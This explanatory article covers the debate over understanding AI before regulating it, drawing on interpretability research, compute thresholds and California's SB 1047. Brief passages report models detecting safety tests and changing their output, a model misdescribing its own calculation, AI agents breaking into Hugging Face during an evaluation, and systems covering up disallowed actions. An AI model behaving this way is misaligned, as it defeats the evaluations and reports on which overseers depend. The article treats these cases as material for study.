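# Understanding AI before regulating it: the debate over informed regulation, redesign and rejection

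## What it means to understand AI before regulating it

Informed regulation of artificial intelligence is the idea that governments should know what AI systems do, and preferably how they do it, before they write rules for them. Hardly anyone objects to this general idea, but people disagree about what to do while much of that knowledge is missing. Few legislators have technical training, public agencies depend on AI companies for much of what they know about AI, and the companies cannot fully explain how their own products behave. Some people conclude that governments should wait until they know more. Others want rules now, partly because rules can help governments learn more. Others want developers to build AI differently or stop building it, and some would decline to use it regardless of what anyone learns.

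The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

### Three kinds of understanding

"We do not understand AI" can be a complaint about legislators, about regulators or about the state of science.

Technical literacy is a lawmaker's general grasp of what AI systems do and how developers make them. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, report that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never or rarely use AI. Roger Wicker, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked whether he did. Restrictions are part of the reason, since senators are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can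 barely use it* (2026). But using AI is different from being literate about it. Senator Tim Kaine said that he had read a lot about AI and did not need to use it in order to legislate, while plenty of daily users could not explain how a chatbot is made. Representative Don Beyer is unusual in having gone back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

Technical capacity is a public body's ability to test AI systems and judge developers' claims for itself, which takes staff, money, computing power and access. Congress once had some of the staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house think tank that lawmakers could consult about new technologies. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, for its loss in 1995 and wants Congress to rebuild it. Lawmakers who understand AI would not make up for such a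 loss. If the company selling a model is the only source on whether it can help someone make a weapon, even a well-informed senator has to rely on the company's word. This is usually called information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows more about its system than the regulator does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, adds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

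Scientific understanding means knowing why a model behaves as it does, and developers also have too little of it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared Claude's explanations of its own working with what they could observe inside the model. In one case Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that their techniques showed "no evidence at all" of one.

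These kinds of understanding can exist without each other. A regulator can find through testing that a model gives dangerous advice even if nobody knows why it does. A complete theory of the model would not help the regulator if the developer kept that theory secret. So "understand first" could mean a few weeks of briefings for senators, several years of hiring and equipping an agency, or a research programme with no known end date. People who use the phrase do not always say which they mean.

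### How developers train a frontier model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. A food-delivery app, for example, lets customers tip the driver because someone programmed it to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* to contrast ordinary software with AI. Developers of a frontier model set up a process that produces the instructions it uses to summarise a document, rather than writing those instructions themselves.

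The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of simple units in layers, each unit passing numbers to units in the next layer. Every connection has a strength, or weight, and a frontier model has many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In rough outline, the developers' software trains a language model by feeding in a stretch of text, from which the network predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions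 of dollars.

The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples. They also collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely, and they set it mathematics and programming problems whose solutions software can check. Between rounds they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. When they are satisfied with the results, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content.

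Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but not the weights, which produce the behaviour. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener, similarly, picks the species and puts up the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the model preferred one word to another. Examining single units often doesn't help either, because one unit can respond to unrelated things. A well-known unit in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

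Interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside models, has made some progress on this. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept) in one medium-sized model, but suspected that even a small one contains a billion or more. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to turn the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some moment into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. When the team applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions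 suggested that the model's internal state sometimes registered that it was being tested, even when its written output never mentioned a test. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers had to corroborate their findings by other methods.

Specialists disagree about how fully researchers can understand the inner workings of AI models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from trying to understand the mechanisms fully and towards safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an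 October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons (the network's units) in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the apparent tangle in early networks came from mostly fixable faults. Waiting for the science looks much more sensible if he is right than if the two large teams are. Even so, knowing what most neurons respond to is not enough to predict what the whole model will do when it is used, for example, in a hospital.

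Until that changes, regulators have to rely on evaluations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry about regulating in ignorance is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, people and firms have adapted to the technology, and control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from the book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

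The ignorance Collingridge had in mind concerns a technology's consequences for society, which is separate from the opacity of neural networks. Even if engineers could interpret every weight, they would still not know what AI will do to schooling or the job market. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two professors who study technology regulation, write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that experts understand how AI works but nobody knows its long-term effects. The apparent contradiction with Amodei probably arises because they mean the general principles of the technology and he means the particular mechanisms inside a trained model. Regulators can also be wrong about which danger to study. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour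 and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels.

Genus and Stirling point out that many who cite Collingridge's dilemma leave out his practical lesson. Because mistakes are to be expected, he argued, a society should prefer technologies and decisions whose mistakes it can find quickly and undo cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options open and, where costs are uncertain, choosing those with low fixed costs. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shows at least the last two. Lead time is less of a problem, because a company can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers fairly fast. However, once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them.

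Regulation since 1980 has gone better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a novel engine emits pollutants that chemists already know. They also did well with aviation and with nuclear power, which Collingridge had regarded as the strongest example of his dilemma. Both involved relatively few facilities, with competent operators who could build in layers of precaution. The harder cases the article lists are risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined.

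General-purpose AI arguably belongs in all of the hard-to-regulate categories, although frontier training, like nuclear power, is concentrated in a small number of well-resourced companies. Pollution control typically arrived late and then caught up, but the article counts this as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Whether AI meets that condition is one of the main disagreements in this debate.

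The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow fast and evidence about risks comes slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge's main concern about delay was the loss of control over a technology. The report's emphasis is slightly different because it also considers the harm people suffer while they wait.

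### One premise, several conclusions

Supporters of delaying binding rules until government has studied AI further present this as the most cautious response. Its appeal is option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser attribute the advice to Silicon Valley libertarians, among others, and reject it. They argue that inaction also shapes events, and that waiting for clarity is a bit like letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

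Their alternative is to regulate in order to learn. Government adopts rules early, expects some of them to be wrong, and revises them as evidence comes in. Evidence-seeking rules, such as a duty to report incidents, fit this approach well because their main purpose is to produce knowledge about risks. The two professors concede that agreement on a law is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even after the evidence has changed.

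Supporters of redesign focus on changing the technology rather than on when to regulate it. They argue that if nobody can understand or control the present kind of AI, developers should build a safer kind. They can point to climate policy, which tries to replace coal while still supplying electricity. This approach requires a substitute that does the same job without the harm, and it is far from settled whether one exists for AI.

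A pause is a halt that ends when a stated condition is met, and a ban is a prohibition with no built-in end. Refusal is the position that people should not adopt some or all AI, however well government regulates it. Of the three positions, refusal depends least on ignorance of AI, since someone who objects to what AI does to work or art may object more strongly the better they understand it. However, one narrow form of refusal follows directly from opacity. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders can't use unexplainable models because the law requires them to be able to explain their decisions.

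People use the same premise to support quite different positions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It did so partly on the grounds that not even the creators of such systems could understand or reliably control them. Two years later Amodei made much the same diagnosis, calling it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work. But he concluded that people can only steer the technology, not stop it. He asked for more interpretability research, export controls on chips to gain time, and a light rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He thought compulsory inspection of models' insides was premature because it was unclear what a law should require. Amodei runs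 a company that sells these models, which is a reason to examine his claim that stopping is impossible more carefully, though it does not refute the claim.

Others think the premise matters less than it seems. The researcher Sayash Kapoor warned in an interview with VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the inference that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they do not fully understand. On this view, the test for most technologies is whether they perform reliably. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, cites the Collingridge dilemma in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* as a reason to avoid repeating the delay over social media, and says that policymakers do not need deep technical knowledge to act. Representative Frank Pallone, who thinks he has never used AI, told Otterbein and colleagues that nobody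 needs to take heroin to know that government should regulate it. His comparison answers the demand that lawmakers use AI themselves, but it is weaker against demands for other kinds of understanding, because heroin law rests on a long medical record that others compiled, and frontier models have no record of comparable depth.

So "we do not understand this" settles rather little until someone adds a view about how reversible the mistakes are, whether anyone could enforce a halt, and who has to prove their case. Events have kept all of these questions open:

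- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each announce an AI safety institute, a public body for testing advanced models.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- January 2025: the first International AI Safety Report appears.
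- September 2025: California enacts a narrower law that centres on transparency.
- Autumn 2025: the European Commission announces that it will revise the EU's AI Act before the act is fully in force.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an order that seeks to override state AI laws.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.
- September 2026: members of Congress introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, while News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that Congress is unlikely to pass anything on AI before the midterm elections beyond a weak measure on electricity costs.
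- December 2026: Anthropic's interpretability team sets out its turn towards nearer-term safety work.

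## Whether regulators need technical understanding

The argument for understanding AI before regulating it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule must name what it regulates.
2. A rule that names the wrong thing either misses the harm or burdens people who do none.
3. Only technical knowledge can tell the right thing from the wrong one.
4. So lawmakers need technical knowledge before they can regulate AI well.

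Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at the software company Transcend, writes in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "if you're going to regulate something, you have to understand how it works."

Supporters of the argument differ over what lawmakers need to know. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote in his letter *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI*, while the EU's AI Act was still pending, that few regulators understood AI's benefits and harms well enough to write effective laws. His examples of missing knowledge are how AI-targeted advertisements affect elections and how chatbots' output influences people, which a computer science course would not teach. Large AI companies hold most of the relevant data, so Ng wants governments to make them disclose their activities in detail, much as listed companies disclose their finances.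 His version of the argument therefore supports an early disclosure rule rather than a delay.

Bruce Schneier, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Harvard, says in the World Economic Forum's *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking* (2019) that it is no longer acceptable for politicians not to understand how technologies such as machine learning work. But he is not asking them to become experts. He says legislators have always regulated specialised fields they know little about by relying on knowledgeable staff or on colleagues they trust who know the field. His model is public health, where medical researchers work closely with policymakers.

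Some of the technical knowledge that regulators lacked did not exist yet. In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU act required developers to evaluate their most powerful models using state-of-the-art protocols, but for many risks nobody had devised an evaluation. The paper called for research to build the missing tools and for more technical staff in government to use them.

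### How well the premises hold

Many laws don't name a technology. A ban on racial discrimination in lending, for example, binds a bank whether a clerk or an AI model rejects the applicant. The premise that a rule must name the technology it regulates therefore applies mainly to AI-specific rules, especially those about frontier models, which have no single use that a drafter could name instead.

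De Jesus cites two bills, in California and Florida, as examples of rules that target the wrong thing. They would require watermarks on certain AI-generated content, but engineers have no watermark that reliably survives, and he notes that Google's Gemini 2.0 could remove them. Such a law would burden honest users, while anyone who wanted to deceive people would strip the watermark out. The harm from this kind of mistake depends on what the rule requires. A firm wrongly subjected to a reporting rule has to fill in some forms, but one wrongly subjected to a licensing rule may have to withdraw a product. How sure lawmakers should be before risking either mistake is a separate question about standards of proof.

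Some regulatory decisions are political as well as technical. Reuel and colleagues mention an EU requirement that developers check their data for bias, which requires a definition of fairness. A statistician can list the competing definitions, but choosing one is a political decision. Technical knowledge still seems to help lawmakers who have it. De Jesus reports that Steve Elkins, a Minnesota state representative, drew on a long career in IT when he designed the first privacy act to make companies keep an inventory of their data.

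### An example: the computation threshold

Rules based on training computation are a good test of the argument because the drafter has to choose both a quantity to measure and a number. Training computation is the count of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

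The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that computation is only one of the possible criteria. Developers of models that qualify as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The model in the example falls just short of the threshold. Training it on another two trillion tokens would make it exceed the threshold, probably without making it noticeably more dangerous. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

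A rule based on training compute applies to very large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an indirect but practical proxy for risk, because operations can be counted fairly objectively and government can intervene early. Tests for dangerous capabilities, by comparison, do not cover kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated.

The rule misses capability gained after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways this happens. Users or developers can spend more computation when the model runs (inference), letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. They can connect the model to software that gives it tools and a memory. They can also compress its abilities into a model small enough for consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in a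 single pass might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model gets enough extra computation at inference. Neither the EU act nor the American order imposed any duties tied to inference, and Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient by themselves.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough repair, which is to score models by a weighted sum of logarithms:

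a × log(training computation) + b × log(inference computation)

If the weights a and b are equal, a hundredfold increase in inference makes up for a hundredfold cut in training. This is difficult for a regulator because the law has to classify a model before customers decide how much computation to use for inference.

Verification is also a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU threshold relies on the assumptions that training computation can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. None of the regimes the paper examines has an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. Reuel and colleagues made much the same criticism two years earlier.

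To see these gaps, a drafter has to know that capability can come from running a model as well as from training it, that a small model can inherit much of a large one's ability, and that developers supply the figures. A drafter does not need to know how to train a model to understand this, and a good adviser could explain it in an afternoon if the drafter thought to ask. But even a well-informed drafter would have had trouble foreseeing how soon the first point would matter. The Council of the EU approved the act in May 2024, and long reasoning at inference became a selling point only that September, with OpenAI's o1 model. The European Commission's power to update the threshold without full parliamentary approval therefore seems at least as valuable as getting the number right at the start.

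Specialists do not agree on the number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that specify thresholds would prohibit training above ceilings that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. Part of this disagreement is presumably about how much risk to accept, which is not a question engineers can settle. Legislators have not settled it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

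### Objections and replies

Alexander Pascal thinks policymakers can manage without deep technical knowledge. In his Harvard Magazine interview, he advises them to spend less effort on governing different kinds of system and more on deciding what the technology should be for, then to set incentives and means of accountability, as they do with other products. He says elected officials understand people and what matters to them.

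However, other products have expert regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six arrangements that govern AI or could serve as a model for doing so, and found the least strain in the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them narrow enough for its reviewers to assess, and it can order recalls. A legislator can treat AI like a medical device without knowing how either works, as long as some agency knows. Pascal has a good answer to people who want every lawmaker to have a deep technical education, but his proposal still depends on regulators' technical capacity.

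Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, thinks government already defers too much to technologists. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, a Mercatus Center essay, Mittelsteadt (2023) found that only four of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee had nontechnical backgrounds. His main example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Economists are the people to ask whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, but the task force's 104-page report has only two paragraphs on this underlying problem and far more on how to run the resource. Mittelsteadt cites market research that found computing is not a substantial barrier in most cases, so the task force may have designed a solution to a problem that hardly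 existed.

This is a good argument for adding economists but not for removing engineers, which Mittelsteadt does not propose. He writes that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity. Reuel and colleagues reject the idea that technical fixes alone can deal with AI's harms, so their position is closer to his than the papers' titles suggest. The harder problem is which technologists government listens to. Mittelsteadt recalls that Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study licences for powerful models soon after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is entangled with the firms' own interests, and this is one route to regulatory capture. A government with no experts of its own will probably rely on the firms' experts.

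Another objection is that law already governs people and firms whose inner workings nobody can read. Driving examiners test how a learner drives, and courts can convict a company without a theory of how its board thinks. Regulators could judge AI by its conduct in the same way. This is largely right. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its architecture.

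But judging AI models by their conduct works only if they behave similarly when they are not being tested. Driving examiners know from long experience how people who pass the test go on to drive. Nobody has comparable experience of frontier models, and according to research that Rost cites, these models recognise safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their output in response. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, which took the right equipment and the skill to use it, but did not require reading the software. The case for judging by conduct is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring regulators to have scientific understanding than against requiring them to have technical capacity.

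### Talking to developers and building models

How skilled a regulator's staff must be depends on the kind of expertise they need. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without that ability. Collins noticed interactional expertise in himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in 2000 he could argue with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build 4-kilometre instruments.

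Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise revisited I*, hold that an outsider who is fluent in a field's language can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that, in principle, no test using language alone could tell the two apart. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong, though they did not find its limit when they tested it in imitation games with blind people.

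If Collins and Evans are even roughly right, a regulator's staff need not be able to train a frontier model, but they do need fluency. That takes long immersion, so a few briefings would not be enough. Collins and Evans object to a "lite" version that would let people claim expertise without showing how they got it. They also suggest that fluency decays without regular contact with practitioners. In frontier AI, many practitioners work for the companies that a regulator oversees, so maintaining fluency carries some risk of capture. Even basic fluency is missing in places. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, a national authority supervises and advises a company that is developing an AI system, and *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) describes both sides as experts who lack each other's vocabulary.

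Rost argues that AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, and that this expertise starts to fall short as systems become more capable. Someone who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still ask whether other experts agree, how the expert fares against rivals and how often the expert has been right. These checks depend on a community of human peers. A frontier model has no such community, and much of its track record comes from evaluations that it may be able to game. Rost adds that Britain's AI Security Institute has documented capabilities that exceed its evaluators' expertise.

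His ratings give this only modest support. He scored each arrangement on six dimensions, such as accountability and legitimacy, and counted how many were strained or failing:

| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic tools in criminal sentencing | 3 |
| US Food and Drug Administration | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

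The AI becomes more capable relative to its overseers from top to bottom, but the scores do not rise steadily. Rost was the only rater. He acknowledges that the most capable systems also have some of the weakest institutions, so either capability or weak institutions could explain the pattern.

The argument also has a gap. If the problem is that nobody can follow a model's reasoning, contributory expertise does not solve it, because even the engineers who build frontier models cannot fully explain them. An agency that hired such engineers would run better tests and ask developers harder questions, but it still could not fully explain the models.

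Rost's more useful point is that correcting or halting a system depends mainly on legal authority and good institutional design, whereas justifying a decision to the people it affects, and letting them contest it, requires someone who can follow the decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), his companion paper, notes that regulators of language models can already inspect outputs but can't fully trace the reasoning. An agency in that position could withdraw a hiring model, but it might be unable to tell a rejected applicant why the model turned her down.

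### If full understanding is out of reach

Anthropic's interpretability team stopped trying to explain models completely, and Lindsey's reasons for the change also matter to regulators. People usually check on a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but the team worries that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so the team now puts a lot of effort into finding out why such things happen.

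Cammarata's more hopeful view may be right, but two of the teams best placed to achieve full understanding no longer treat it as their main goal. If a government waited for it anyway, companies would keep releasing models in the meantime, under few rules because nobody understood the models. Someone who thinks full understanding is essential has a better case for delaying the release of models than for delaying regulation.

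Regulators can do a fair amount with partial understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their tool for translating a model's internal states into text and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The team released its code and trained versions for popular open models, so a public body could try the method itself.

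Interpretability tools can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions. Several popular interpretability methods fail in a similar way, producing plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a law required developers to explain their models' decisions, a developer could submit an explanation from a method that does equally well on an untrained network, and an official who did not know to ask for that comparison would have no reason to reject it. This is a better example for the precondition argument than the computation threshold, because a short briefing on how AI works would probably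 not cover it.

### Experiments on informing legislators

The precondition argument assumes that lawmakers would use technical information if they had it. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University tested a small part of this assumption with a non-partisan AI think tank, in a study described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). They sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, for example about the faulty arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or about competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control email described only the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed competition or ethics, and they invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers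 measured engagement, meaning whether someone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, and treats the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well. Legislators responded more in states with no previous AI laws and in better-resourced legislatures, although the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

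The experiment counted clicks and did not measure whether anyone learned anything or wrote a better bill. The percentages are relative to the control group, so a 34% rise could still mean few additional legislators. In many offices, a staff member may have clicked instead of the legislator. The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators who now hear about AI constantly might respond differently.

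Other experiments come closer to measuring changes of position, though not on AI. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in person, each on four real bills chosen at random from 16, to see how the information changed their positions. He describes the work in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, which introduces it as an optimistic account of lawmakers. Who provides the expertise seems to matter a great deal. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which expertise from lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, while the same expertise from a legislative staffer did. This supports Schneier's advice to put technologists on the staff, and suggests that legislators are warier of interested experts than the fear of capture implies. But the staff need the knowledge first. Samuel Hammond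 of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer, in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, that congressional aides tell him their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction.

ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 initial briefings that the campaign group gave to British parliamentarians and their staff, beginning in September 2024. The group asked parliamentarians to support a public statement on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The briefings had no comparison group, and a signature is clearer evidence of agreement than of understanding. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (2024) reports a controlled comparison of four kinds of information: public concern, rival parties' attention, news stories and statistics about a problem. The study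 did not test explanations of how a technology works.

Stories can attract attention and still harm the cause they serve. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. AI can now make stories more persuasive to the public by tailoring them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies. This moved attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading an expert's text did, among 894 participants. The difference was only 0.16 on science funding, among 1,007 participants. Lobbyists could try the same technique on legislators, and there is no obvious reason it would work only for sound policies.

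## How much evidence to require before acting

A legislator who has good information about AI still has to decide whether that information justifies a law. California politicians faced this decision in 2024 and 2025, when a dispute over one bill turned into a dispute over what counts as evidence.

### California's bill, veto and expert report

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. No AI model had caused such harm, so the case for the bill rested on predictions.

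Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. Before release, it would have had to run those tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes most of this as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. But the bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To apply that provision, somebody would have had to judge how likely an unprecedented event was.

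In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He also would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted any California-only approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Yet he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

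It is hard to find a consistent standard of evidence in this. A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so Newsom was not asking for proof of past harm. His warning about small models was also a prediction, and he offered no data for it. But he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month, which he said dealt with "specific, known risks". So in practice he seems to have found observed harm much more persuasive. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped craft the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

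Newsom asked a group of experts to provide the missing analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that one of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had vocally opposed SB 1047 and that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

In June 2025 the group published its findings in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It relied on the first International AI Safety Report for the state of the science and made no forecast of its own. Contributors to the safety report disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and found partial evidence for all three views. If California had made regulation conditional on agreement about how fast AI would advance, it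 would still have had no basis for regulating.

Bommasani and colleagues argue instead for a broader idea of evidence. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They therefore want policymakers to use historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as well as records of harm. The nuclear example makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb from well-tested theory, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a model will do. But it does show that observed harm is not the only evidence that counts.

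They also reported that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Developers still disclosed little. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure, more outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

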